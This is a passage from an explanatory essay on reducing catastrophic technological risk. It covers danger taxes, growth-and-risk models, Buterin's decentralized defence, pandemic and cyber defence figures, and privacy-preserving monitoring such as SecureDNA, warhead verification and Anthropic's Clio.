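Even when everyone agrees that a technology is protective, companies may not develop enough of it. Billions of people benefit when a firm makes a pandemic less likely, but they never pay the firm for it. Firms that increase the risk also bear only a small part of the harm. Nielsen wants to change markets so that safety is also in companies' own interest. One option is a tax equal to the expected harm that a product does to others. If a product had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a trillion dollars of damage, the tax would be $100 million a year, and the company could reduce it by making the product safer.

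Nielsen suggests considering a "danger tax" of this kind for AI, but acknowledges that it would be hard to design. Governments would have to estimate harms that have not happened yet. If the chance of disaster were really 1 in 100, the tax in the example would be a hundred times too low. An AI model that poses such a risk may also bring large benefits to people who do not pay for it. A company might move to a country without the tax, so governments would again need to coordinate.

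Governments and funders did some of what the principle recommends in 2025 and 2026, usually without using its name. President Trump's order of May 2025, which called for the new DNA screening rules, also required agencies to suspend funding for dangerous experiments that make pathogens more harmful. Three months later, the US health department slowed protective research as well when it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. It said it would support other kinds of vaccine, but mRNA vaccines are among the quickest to adapt to a new virus.

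Funding for AI safety has grown from a low base. In 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical research, and Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for work on making AI systems behave as intended. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers current efforts far too small for the risk. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model was a small step toward slowing AI development.

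### Whether faster growth is safer

If all technology advanced twice as fast, a ten-year gap between a weapon and the defence against it would shrink to five years, and the risk in the earlier example would fall from 18 to 10 per cent. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use this effect to argue that people who care about long-term survival should usually want faster progress.

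In their simplest model, the yearly risk δ depends only on the level of technology, *A*. The chance that civilization survives is

*S* = exp(−∫ δ(*A*) / *Ȧ* d*A*)

where *Ȧ* is the speed at which technology advances. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, and so halves the accumulated risk. If the world needs 50 years to cross a dangerous stretch with a risk of 1 per cent a year, its chance of surviving the crossing is about 61 per cent. If it needs only 25 years, the chance is 78 per cent. Stopping would be fatal in this model, because the world would then face its current risk every year until a catastrophe happened.

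Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that faster progress helps only if advanced technology eventually becomes safe enough for the yearly risk to fall towards zero, and only if everything that affects the risk speeds up too. In one of their examples, technology makes the world more dangerous while better policies and tools make it safer at a fixed pace. With one choice of numbers, civilization has a 14 per cent chance of surviving forever. Speeding up the technology but not the safeguards can reduce that chance to zero.

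One explanation for why the future might be safer uses a model with a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce risk. As people get richer, an extra purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend a larger share on safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy may be an example of this shift.

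In the model, consumption is *Ax* and yearly risk is proportional to *A*^α *x*^β, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that the planner allows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, so restraint reduces risk more strongly than technology raises it. For example, if α is 1 and β is 2, and the planner cuts *x* from 1 to one third as technology quadruples, consumption rises by a third and yearly risk falls by more than half. Yearly risk can therefore rise at first and later fall. In a 2025 revision, they conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

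The model's weakest assumption is the planner. According to a summary of his objections to an early version of the model, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that spending more on safety will necessarily be enough, or that real societies will choose the best policy. He also objected that the early version treated consumption as the source of risk, when technology is the more likely source. The later model links risk to technology. In a 2019 forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter pointed out that fear of conquest could drive states to develop dangerous weapons however rich they were. A world with a planner who could prevent this would already have left the semi-anarchic default condition.

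The model is also less reassuring about discoveries that are dangerous in themselves. If each new experiment carries a fixed risk whenever it takes place, doing the experiments sooner does not change the total risk, and stopping them would make the world safer. If a black ball brought a 50 per cent risk of devastation each year, shortening the gap between it and the defence from ten years to five would reduce the total risk only from 99.9 to 97 per cent, so the defence would have to come first or almost immediately afterwards.

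Tabarrok, who doubts that a global surveillance state would reduce existential risk, makes a similar case for fast progress on many fronts. He argues that if every dangerous technology has an antidote, having more inventors at work at once makes it more likely that both are found together. He adds that regulators often hold back antidotes along with dangers, and that a ban on laser isotope separation would stop law-abiding power companies more reliably than North Korea. These are good reasons to keep restrictions narrow. But finding a weapon and its antidote at the same time would not make people safe, because an attacker might need to use the weapon only once, while defenders would have to protect everyone.

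### When attack keeps the advantage

Bostrom accepts that differential development alone cannot deal with a lasting vulnerability. Some defences may be much harder to invent than the weapons they are meant to stop. In other cases, destruction may keep the advantage over defence even at "technological maturity", when people have close to the greatest possible control over nature. He thinks nuclear weapons may already be a danger with no adequate protective technology.

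In that case there is no gap to close. At 2 per cent a year, the cumulative risk reaches 87 per cent after a century. Faster growth would not help, because the yearly risk would never fall towards zero. Delaying the weapon by ten years would still give people ten more years without it. Bostrom notes that many would value this even if they thought devastation was unavoidable, since they and the people they love might die before it came.

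## Defence without a central authority

Decentralized defence is protection that many people and organizations can adopt without a central authority that watches everybody. Bostrom's warning that attack may keep its advantage over defence does not apply to every dangerous technology. If clean air in every building could stop an engineered virus from spreading, governments would have much less reason to watch everyone who might release one.

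Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has built a philosophy around defence without a central authority. He introduced it in a 2023 essay on techno-optimism and developed it in *d/acc* (2025), which stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Like Bostrom, Buterin wants protective technology to come first, but he adds that it should not give more power to central authorities.

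Vitalik Buterin distinguishes four kinds of defence. Physical defence includes power, food and communications systems that keep working when long supply chains break. Biological defence protects people from pathogens. Cyber defence protects computers when everyone can agree who the attacker is, such as when a thief empties a stranger's account. Information defence covers cases where this is less clear, such as a dispute over whether a claim is false. One of his examples is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that shows a correction only if people who usually disagree find it helpful.

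Buterin quotes Bostrom's description of the freedom tag and objects that central authorities are often the source of risk. His main example is Covid-19. He argues that governments had funded research that may have started the pandemic, that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air, and that compulsory measures provoked a political backlash. The first charge is unproven, because scientists still dispute where the virus came from. The mistake about airborne spread is better evidence for his view, since it led people in many countries to scrub surfaces when they should have opened windows.

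He also thinks that easy defence favours free societies. In the interview *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration*, he contrasts island powers, which could be open and interested in trade, with the peoples of the Mongolian steppe, who had to conquer or be conquered. It is plausible that people who can protect themselves have less need of a powerful protector, but the historical contrast is loose, since Japan, an island country, spent centuries under military rulers.

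### How much transmission has to fall

Buterin illustrates biological defence with a story set in 2042. A new virus appears, and within a day people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Most do nothing, because filters already clean the air in most buildings. About 60 per cent follow a simple rule of putting on a mask when the tester beeps and staying at home if they test positive. Two months later the outbreak is over, and nobody has had to order a lockdown.

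An outbreak shrinks when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. If each case would infect *R* others without any protection, transmission has to fall by more than

1 − 1/*R*

That is 67 per cent if each case infects 3 others, roughly as with the first strain of Covid-19, and 90 per cent if each infects 10.

Several imperfect measures can together bring *R*, the number of people each case infects, below 1. Suppose cleaner air halves transmission, and 60 per cent of people cut their remaining transmission by 70 per cent. If *R* was 3, it falls to 3 × 0.5 × 0.58, or about 0.87, and the outbreak dies out. If *R* was 10, it falls only to 2.9, and the outbreak keeps growing. This calculation assumes that the measures work independently, but air filters do little for two people talking face to face.

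Defences that fall short of the threshold still slow an outbreak. If each case infects 3 others after five days, the number of new cases grows from 1,000 to 100 million in about 52 days. Halving transmission extends this to 142 days, which might be long enough to develop a vaccine and start using it. An attacker could remove much of this delay by infecting many people at once. Even with transmission halved, an outbreak that started with 100,000 cases would reach 100 million in about 85 days.

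### Detecting and blocking an engineered virus

*Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt 2022) is the most detailed plan for defending against a deliberate pandemic. Its author, the biologist Kevin Esvelt, expected that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to get the information they needed to start a pandemic alone. If 30,000 people had the ability, and one person in a million was willing, the chance that at least one of the 30,000 was willing would be about 3 per cent. But people with the training may be more likely to be willing than others. Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme was led by a man who had studied virology.

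Esvelt wants to delay misuse, partly by screening DNA orders, while building systems that reliably detect new threats and prevent nearly all infections. Ordinary tests look for known pathogens, so they could miss an engineered one. Laboratories can instead sequence all the genetic material in a sample of sewage and look for anything that is becoming exponentially more common. This method would matter most for a virus like HIV, which spread for decades before doctors noticed it. It monitors a city's sewage without recording what any individual does.

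Esvelt emphasizes germicidal lamps and respirators for essential workers as ways to prevent infections. A good respirator protects its wearer even if nobody else has one. If the people who run farms, power stations and hospitals can keep working safely, a pandemic may not bring down civilization even if it kills many people.

### What the measures have achieved

Germicidal ultraviolet light has performed better in laboratories than in ordinary life. In a room-sized chamber, lamps emitting far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that barely penetrates skin, removed about 98 per cent of airborne bacteria. But in a trial of germicidal ultraviolet units in Australian care homes, the main comparison showed no significant drop in respiratory infections, though a secondary analysis suggested a reduction of about 12 per cent. People in care homes also infect each other in places the lamps do not reach.

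In the Italian region of Marche, pupils in classrooms with mechanical ventilation had at least 74 per cent less risk of catching Covid-19 at school than pupils in other classrooms. The study was not randomized, so the ventilated schools may have differed in other ways. In a large randomized trial in rural Bangladesh, promoting masks raised the share of people who wore one properly from 13 to 42 per cent and reduced confirmed symptomatic infections by about 9 per cent. The masks may have cut wearers' own risk by much more than that, because most villagers still did not wear one properly.

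None of these results shows that a whole society could cut transmission by 90 per cent without severe restrictions. Cutting it by 67 per cent looks more achievable, but it would require clean air in most shared buildings, and far fewer have it today. The United States has had a standard for controlling airborne infection in buildings since 2023, but it is voluntary.

Vaccines take longer to deploy than to design. Moderna gave a volunteer the first dose of its Covid-19 vaccine about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, but British and American regulators did not authorize any vaccine until December 2020, about eleven months after publication. Trials took up most of that time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that procedure also took some of it. American officials held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results,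 possibly because they had to announce such meetings 15 days in advance.

### Finding flaws in software

Unlike doctors, software defenders can copy a repair to millions of computers at almost no cost, but somebody still has to install it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 unpatched computers in about 150 countries, disrupting roughly a third of the health-service trusts in England.

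*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives several reasons for delays in patching. Some systems have to run without interruption, some depend on old software, and some use programs whose developer has gone out of business. An attacker may need only one unpatched computer, and a company that patched 99.9 per cent of its 10,000 computers would still leave ten open.

Better tools for finding flaws help both sides. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, model what happens as both sides put in more effort. Let *N* be the number of flaws in a system, *A* the number the attacker finds and *D* the number the defender finds and fixes. If each side finds flaws at random, the attacker can expect to have

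*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

flaws that the defender has missed. The table assumes ten flaws and equal effort.

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

At first, more effort by both sides helps the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later it helps the defender, who eventually finds and fixes them all. If both sides use similar tools and so tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better than the table shows.

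The model assumes that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime and that every flaw found is fixed on every computer. If defenders found all ten flaws but a third of computers never received the patches, an attacker could still use all ten against those computers.

Early access makes a large difference in this model. If defenders get a powerful tool first and find eight flaws while attackers find two, the attackers can expect 0.4 usable flaws. If attackers get it first and those counts are reversed, they can expect 6.4.

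AI companies put this reasoning into practice in 2026. Early that year, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla fixed most of them in its next release. The model was far worse at exploiting flaws, producing a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. A newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, did so 181 times.

In April Anthropic withheld its AI model Mythos Preview from the public and offered it to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Developers had patched fewer than 1 per cent of these flaws when Anthropic announced the programme. AI may therefore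 greatly improve defenders' ability to find flaws long before it does the same for their ability to fix them.

Giving vetted defenders access first also fits poorly with Buterin's philosophy, because a single company decides who counts as a defender. A small hospital is unlikely to qualify, but it can still benefit if it uses the same operating system as a large bank and installs the updates.

### Why more investment does not always favour defence

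Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in land warfare. An attacker can concentrate its forces on a few points, while a defender who does not know where the attack will come has to spread its forces out. Suppose a border has ten points, each with room for one unit of attacking troops, and at each point only the attackers in excess of twice the defender's strength get through. If each side has two units, the defender has 0.2 at each point, the attacker can fill two points, and a total of 1.2 units get through. With four units each, 0.8 get through, and with five, none do. France's Maginot Line covered only part of its border, and in 1940 the German army went round it.

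The pattern holds only if the number of places to attack is limited and the defender can cover all of them well enough to hold them. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets these conditions. If interceptors stop 90 per cent of missiles, 10 out of 100 get through. If both sides double their forces and the interception rate stays the same, 20 out of 200 get through. The United States spent heavily on the Strategic Defense Initiative during the Cold War without producing a shield that could stop a large attack.

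Some historical evidence is reassuring. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that new technologies seldom shift the balance between attack and defence for long. He cites, among other evidence, a chart of conflict deaths that shows no clear long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths do not measure the balance. Nuclear weapons, for example, give attack a huge advantage, but no state has used one in war since 1945.

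*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) considers pushing the balance towards defence more useful than asking which side has the advantage. This is good advice for an engineer, but someone deciding whether the world needs universal surveillance has to know whether defence can win.

### A defence for every danger

Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against, and because the technology would have to work in every relevant domain. If defences against four independent dangers each had a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all four held would be about 66 per cent.

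Buterin's reply to this kind of worry is that strength in one domain can compensate for weakness in another. Cannons made castles useless, for example, but may not have made war as a whole easier for attackers. The argument may hold for armies, which use many weapons for one purpose, but it is hard to apply to a black ball, because secure computers would not help people dying of an engineered disease.

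Defence is currently weakest in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage there and that AI could increase it. The report also warns that AI tools built for defence may speed up attacks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will accelerate computational biology more than drug development, which depends on slow experiments. If so, an attacker's design work could speed up more than a defender's clinical trials. Air filters and respirators have an advantage here because they work against a new virus before anyone has studied it.

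There is no cheap defence against nuclear blasts. In the easy-nukes scenario, attackers carry their bombs by hand, so even a perfect missile shield would be useless. People could only protect themselves by leaving cities for smaller towns. If 8,000 attackers each killed a million people in a crowded city, everyone would die. The same number of attacks on smaller towns, killing 100,000 people each, would kill 800 million. That is below Bostrom's threshold for devastation, 1.2 billion deaths, but abandoning the cities might reduce output enough to count as devastation anyway.

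### Who pays and who is left out

Markets supply too little of this protection, as they do with protective technology in general. Nielsen pointed out in 2023 that neither Bostrom nor Buterin had solved this problem. Buterin offered two partial answers in his 2025 essay.

Legal liability is one form of defence that needs no central authority. If an AI system hacked into a laboratory's equipment and used it to cause a disaster, the equipment's owner would be liable along with the people who built or ran the AI. Owners everywhere would then have a reason to secure their machines, and no regulator would have to tell them how. But a company worth $10 million has no more financial reason to prevent a trillion-dollar disaster than a $10 million one.

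The other is a funding method he calls deep funding. People judge large questions badly. In one study, participants offered about $80 whether the money would save 2,000 birds or 200,000. Deep funding therefore asks jurors only to compare two projects and say which contributed more to a third. Competing AI models fill in the comparisons nobody has made, and the method gives most weight to the models whose answers best match the jurors'. This could divide money more sensibly, but somebody still has to provide it.

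Even cheap defences spread unevenly. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted that governments and big companies would protect themselves first, leaving behind small firms, poor states and individuals. Covid-19 vaccines followed this pattern. At the end of 2021, a year after the first authorizations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. The 2018 paper suggested building defences into products that everyone already uses, as browser makers do, or selling them at low prices.

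A pandemic defence can tolerate some gaps. If a measure gave complete protection to 70 per cent of people, each case of a disease with an *R* of 3 would infect 0.9 others on average, and the disease would die out. But this assumes that protected and unprotected people mix evenly. If the other 30 per cent lived mainly among themselves, for instance in a few poor countries, the disease would keep spreading there almost as fast as before.

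### Which vulnerabilities it could close

Decentralized defence works best against Type-1 dangers that have to spread through something people can protect, such as indoor air or computer networks. It could remove the vulnerability created by a moderately contagious virus and might limit a more contagious one to a survivable disaster, but it would offer almost no protection against easy nukes.

This kind of defence has more mixed value against the other types. Against Type-2a vulnerabilities, resilient power and food supplies would reduce what an attacker gains from a first strike, but they would not remove the weapons. A cheap substitute such as solar power can close a Type-2b vulnerability, because each buyer has a selfish reason to adopt it. Against Type-0 accidents, stockpiles and shelters would help any survivors rebuild, but they would be useless if an experiment turned the Earth into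 strange matter.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2016) discusses a similar limit in *Handling destructive technology*. He accepts that keeping AI under control would only delay the need for global coordination, because other destructive technologies would follow, but he thinks the work is still valuable. If the world has a 20 per cent chance of learning to coordinate before the first such technology arrives, and a 60 per cent chance of doing so before the second, a technical solution to the first danger raises the chance of survival from 20 to 60 per cent. Without a second danger, it would raise the chance to 100 per cent. The solution therefore keeps half its value in this example, which is about the minimum that Christiano expects. One critic thought this far too hopeful, because it requires at least an even chance that a world that had failed to coordinate before the first danger would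 manage it before the next.

The same reasoning applies to air filters and software patches, and Buterin accepts a version of it for AI. If he became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two while people prepared. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a weekly permission, which would cover all chips or none so that no government could exempt its own army. This is central control, though much narrower than the freedom tag. Buterin calls it a stopgap because he too expects laptops to catch up with today's supercomputers, probably within five years.

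## Monitoring that preserves privacy

Buterin's switch for AI chips would work without anyone knowing what the chips were computing. Most dangerous acts are harder to stop without examining something private, such as the DNA sequence a customer orders or the inside of a warhead. But an inspector doesn't always have to see much. A dog trained to smell explosives can check a suitcase without revealing what else is in it.

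*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the dog as an example of structured transparency. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who may know what, when, and what they may do with it.

Rules against misusing information are hard to enforce for three reasons. Anyone who receives a copy of the information can misuse it. Facts also come bundled together, so a doorman who only needs to know that a customer is over 18 also sees the address on her driving licence. And an overseer appointed to prevent misuse usually has to see everything, so someone must watch the overseer.

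### The five parts and their tools

Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five parts and compare each to a feature of sending a letter.

| Part | What it ensures | In a letter | A digital tool for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information without seeing it | The envelope | Computing on encrypted data |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the result to the private data | Leaving sensitive details out | Adding random noise to results |
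| Input verification | The information comes from a trusted source | The signature | Digital signatures and zero-knowledge proofs |
| Output verification | The processing was correct | The wax seal | Audits of data that the auditor cannot read |
| Flow governance | The information serves only its agreed purpose | A safe with a combination lock | Keys split among several holders |

Computing on encrypted data means adding up or comparing numbers without being able to read them. One computer can do this alone, but even simple tasks then take a lot of processing. Several computers can instead share the work, each holding a fragment of the data that is meaningless on its own, but they must exchange many messages. A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, so a customer could prove to a doorman that she is old enough to enter without showing her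 address or date of birth. A key can also be split among several people so that an agreed number of them must cooperate to use it.

Even when data is encrypted, published results can reveal it. If ten patients weigh 70 kilograms on average, and the average falls to 68 after one leaves, anyone can work out that the missing patient weighs 88. Adding random noise to published results prevents this. Under a standard called differential privacy, changing one person's data may change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy.

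Differential privacy suits research on whole populations, but it makes finding individuals almost impossible. If ε is 1, a system that would flag an innocent person 0.1 per cent of the time can flag that same person at most 0.27 per cent of the time if she is building a bomb. A system that has to find one bomb-maker must therefore reveal something about that person, and its designers can at most keep it from revealing much about everyone else.

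### A DNA order from start to finish

SecureDNA, a free system that a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022, comes close to this. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips et al., 2024) describes how it works. Its designers, who include Kevin Esvelt and several well-known cryptographers, had to protect both customers' DNA sequences, which may be valuable trade secrets, and a complete list of dangerous sequences, which could help an attacker.

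1. A customer orders some DNA from a supplier. Software on the supplier's computer cuts the sequence into short overlapping pieces, some only 30 DNA letters long.
2. The software turns each piece into a number, disguises the number with a random value and sends it to several "keyservers".
3. The keyservers apply a secret key to the disguised number and return the result. The supplier's software removes the disguise, which leaves a coded version of the piece.
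4. The software sends the codes to a database that holds the hazard list, coded with the same key. Identical pieces have identical codes, so the database can find matches without holding a readable copy of either the order or the list.
5. The database returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied", with a signed and dated record of the check.

The secret key is necessary because the pieces are short. DNA has four letters, so there are 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible pieces of 30 letters. Without the key, a thousand computers that each tried a billion pieces a second could decode everything in about two weeks. Because the code depends on the key, nobody can test a guess without asking the keyservers, which limit the number of requests.

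To illustrate the disguise with small numbers, suppose a piece corresponds to the number 3 and the key is 5, so its code is 3⁵ = 243. The supplier picks 2 as its random value and sends 3² = 9. The keyserver returns 9⁵ = 59,049, and the supplier takes the square root to get 243. With numbers this small, each side could easily guess the other's secret, but real systems use a form of arithmetic that makes this practically impossible.

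The key can also be split among servers. If one server holds 2 and another holds 3, they return 9² = 81 and 9³ = 729, which multiply to 59,049 again. SecureDNA uses a more flexible method in which, for example, any three of five servers can do the calculation together. The servers regularly change their shares, so a thief would have to break into three of them between changes to steal the key. If each server had an independent 5 per cent chance of being compromised in that time, the chance of at least three being compromised would be about 0.1 per cent.

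| Party | What it learns about an order |
|---|---|
| Customer | The verdict and, for publicly known hazards, what the order matched |
| Supplier | The sequence, which it has to make, and the verdict |
| Keyservers | How many pieces there are |
| Database | How many pieces there are, which of them match a hazard, and possibly whether a piece also appeared in another order |

If the customer owns a benchtop synthesizer, no outside company sees the sequence. Scientists can also add a newly discovered hazard to the database in coded form, without revealing the hazard to the people who run the database. But every entry in the version Baum and colleagues tested was already publicly known.

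Screening this way is cheap. The prototype could check 10 billion DNA letters a year for about $8,000, and Baum and colleagues estimate that $50,000 of central hardware would be enough to screen all the world's DNA orders for five years. A benchtop machine would need a $50 computer.

In a trial on more than 67 million letters of DNA from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China, SecureDNA refused 0.41 per cent of genes. Baum and colleagues report no random false alarms, because every refused gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. But a correct match shows only that the DNA is dangerous, and most people who order such DNA are presumably researchers with good reasons. A researcher can therefore attach a digital permit from her institution's biosafety officer, who is notified whenever she uses it. Because SecureDNA checks for permission instead of trying to infer intentions,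 it largely avoids the false alarms that would burden universal surveillance.

### Who could still abuse it

Software cannot make a supplier screen, and the laws that might require screening still have gaps. Baum and colleagues also expect AI-designed proteins to gradually weaken screening, since a new design may not resemble anything on the list.

Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) independently reviewed the system in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*. They did not break the cryptography, but found that the keyservers and the database could not reliably verify who was contacting them. Under some conditions, an attacker could have used this flaw to get around the request limits that protect the hazard list. A later version of the software corrected it. The SecureDNA team told the reviewers that the list's secrecy was not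 very important, since most known hazards are already public. Sherman and colleagues disagreed, and pointed out that much simpler designs would be enough if secrecy did not matter.

They also describe the foundation as the system's only root of trust. It creates the key, issues the certificates that identify suppliers, and releases the software. Splitting the key therefore protects customers against a dishonest keyserver operator but not against a dishonest foundation. Someone who controlled the list could add a harmless sequence to find out who was ordering it or to delay a rival's research, and the customer would see only that the order was refused.

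### Inspecting a warhead without learning its design

States face a similar problem when they try to disarm. Inspectors want to know that a country is dismantling real warheads, but the country will not reveal how its warheads work. Trask and colleagues cite a solution that Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed in 2014.

The inspector first needs a reference warhead that is almost certainly genuine, perhaps one chosen at random from a deployed missile. A machine fires neutrons through it, and detectors on the far side count how many get through. Those counts would reveal the design, so the host country secretly loads each detector with a starting count. If a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector and 700 to another, the host loads them with 700 and 300. Both then finish at 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing about the design from the equal totals.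 A fake that let 500 through to each would give 1,200 and 800.

The host might cheat by loading the detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test. A host that loaded one set to suit the real warhead and the other to suit the fake would have a 1 in 2 chance of being caught in each round, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of going undetected through ten rounds.

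Researchers showed in 2016 that zero-knowledge warhead verification could tell apart arrangements of metal cubes, but no treaty has used it. It would help with Type-2a vulnerabilities by letting states confirm warhead cuts without revealing weapon secrets. It could not detect warheads hidden elsewhere.

### Watching how people use AI

Some AI companies already monitor private data in aggregate. Anthropic described its system, Clio, in December 2024. An AI model summarizes people's conversations with Claude, leaving out names and other private details, and groups similar conversations. Clio discards groups that are too small and shows analysts a description of the rest. Clio exposed a network of accounts mass-producing spam, although no single conversation had looked suspicious.

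Clio's privacy depends on an AI model following instructions, which is a weaker guarantee than SecureDNA's cryptography. Clio also discards small groups, so it would miss one person asking about a new pathogen, the kind of person who matters most for a Type-1 vulnerability. Anthropic therefore needs other tools to find such people, including software that checks conversations individually.

Outsiders could in turn monitor the companies. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applies the five parts to AI governance, and suggests that even small organizations could audit information they have no right to see. This would make it easier to oversee those who do the monitoring, because each new auditor would no longer need access to everything.

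### Bostrom's hope and Nielsen's proposal

Bostrom's imagined Panopticon blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. To reduce the risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", Bostrom also suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before the system can operate, and giving each official only the information she legitimately needs. He thinks there might be "no fundamental barrier" to a system that is both highly effective and somewhat resistant to abuse.

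The number of parties that must approve a search strongly affects how often abusive requests succeed and justified ones fail. Suppose there are five parties, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of approving an abusive search and a 90 per cent chance of approving a justified one. If all five must agree, only 1 abusive request in 100,000 succeeds, but 41 per cent of justified ones fail. If any three are enough, about 0.9 per cent of abusive requests succeed and the same share of justified ones fail. Neither rule would protect against abuse if a single government could appoint or threaten all five.

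Bostrom himself has doubts about monitoring systems designed to preserve privacy. People might subvert such a system while building it, or its flaws might appear only after a period of normal use. Even if it worked perfectly, it might inspire other governments to build one without the safeguards.

Nielsen asks whether a surveillance system could increase liberty, and calls the goal "provably beneficial surveillance". Such a system would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are now, with many kinds of privacy and the ability to pursue most science. By "provably" he means with very strong guarantees, mathematical where possible and otherwise based on practical safeguards. He offers this as an alternative to provably safe AI, which he thinks would help only if everyone who built advanced AI had good intentions.

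Nielsen is optimistic partly because the big technology companies and the NSA seem to have done surprisingly little harm to individuals, even though Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about a typical East German. He adds that most surveillance organizations have had little outside oversight, have seldom shared their work among people with different motives, and have faced no effective competition. He finds this encouraging because it means designers have hardly begun to try the obvious improvements.

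That is a good reason to do the research, but Nielsen's example of a system that puts its users first, the messaging app Signal, protects people largely by being unable to read their messages. It does not show that a system built to detect plots could be equally trustworthy. He also says that surveillance tends towards monopoly, which would make competition hard to arrange.

### Who chooses the targets

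In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to find known images of child sexual abuse on iPhones. Before a photo went to Apple's cloud storage, the phone would compare a coded version of it with a hidden list. Each match would give Apple one share of a key, and its staff could view the matching photos only after about 30 matches.

Critics objected that a government could order Apple to add other images to the list, such as protest posters, and the same cryptography would then find those. Apple promised to refuse such orders and said it would use only entries supplied by child-safety organizations in at least two jurisdictions. It postponed the plan within weeks and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023, an Apple executive warned that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

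A group of cryptographers and security researchers argued in a 2021 paper that scanning on people's devices amounts to bulk interception, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). One of the researchers, Ronald Rivest, also helped design SecureDNA. His work on SecureDNA is compatible with his objection to device scanning, because a DNA supplier sells a product that can be dangerous, while a phone contains much of its owner's private information.

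The European Union has had a similar dispute since 2022, when the European Commission proposed rules against child abuse material that would have covered even encrypted messages. National governments dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages in November 2025, according to a report quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025). In 2026 negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. A temporary law, in force until April 2028, lets companies scan other messages voluntarily.

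The negotiators still disagree about what companies may look for under permanent rules. At least nine governments want to allow searches for known images, new images and attempts by adults to groom children. The European Parliament wants to allow only searches for known images among specific users, with a judge's permission, according to Rudl (2026) in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to the privacy campaigner Breyer (2026) in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. The talks were due to end on 8 December, but important points were still unresolved on 2 December, according to Reuter (2026) in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*.

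Software can find known images by comparing files with a list, much as SecureDNA compares pieces of DNA. To find new images or grooming, it has to classify content that is not on a list, which makes mistakes more likely and outside checks harder. A system can therefore become much more intrusive while its encryption stays the same. The European text under negotiation is narrower than the 2022 proposal, so this case does not show that purposes always widen. The text became narrower because politicians and campaigners fought over it in public, which would be much harder if the list of targets were secret.

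### Dangers with no digital checkpoint

SecureDNA can check an order because the sequence passes through a computer before the DNA exists. Making a bomb from glass, metal and a battery on a kitchen table involves no such step. A government could add a computer check by making everyone wear a camera. In principle, the camera could analyse its own pictures and report only when it recognized a weapon, so officials would never see most people's footage.

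A hidden list of targets would ease one of Szilard's difficulties, because cameras could scan for the dangerous arrangement without the government telling the public what it was. But the public also couldn't tell whether the list included banned books. A zero-knowledge proof could confirm that several courts had approved every entry, though people would still have to trust the courts about what the entries were.

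Recognizing the bomb on video would also be much harder than comparing DNA sequences, and doing it on encrypted video would take far more computing. Each false alarm would show a stranger the inside of an innocent person's home. Everyone would have to keep the camera on, including people who thought someone might be watching.
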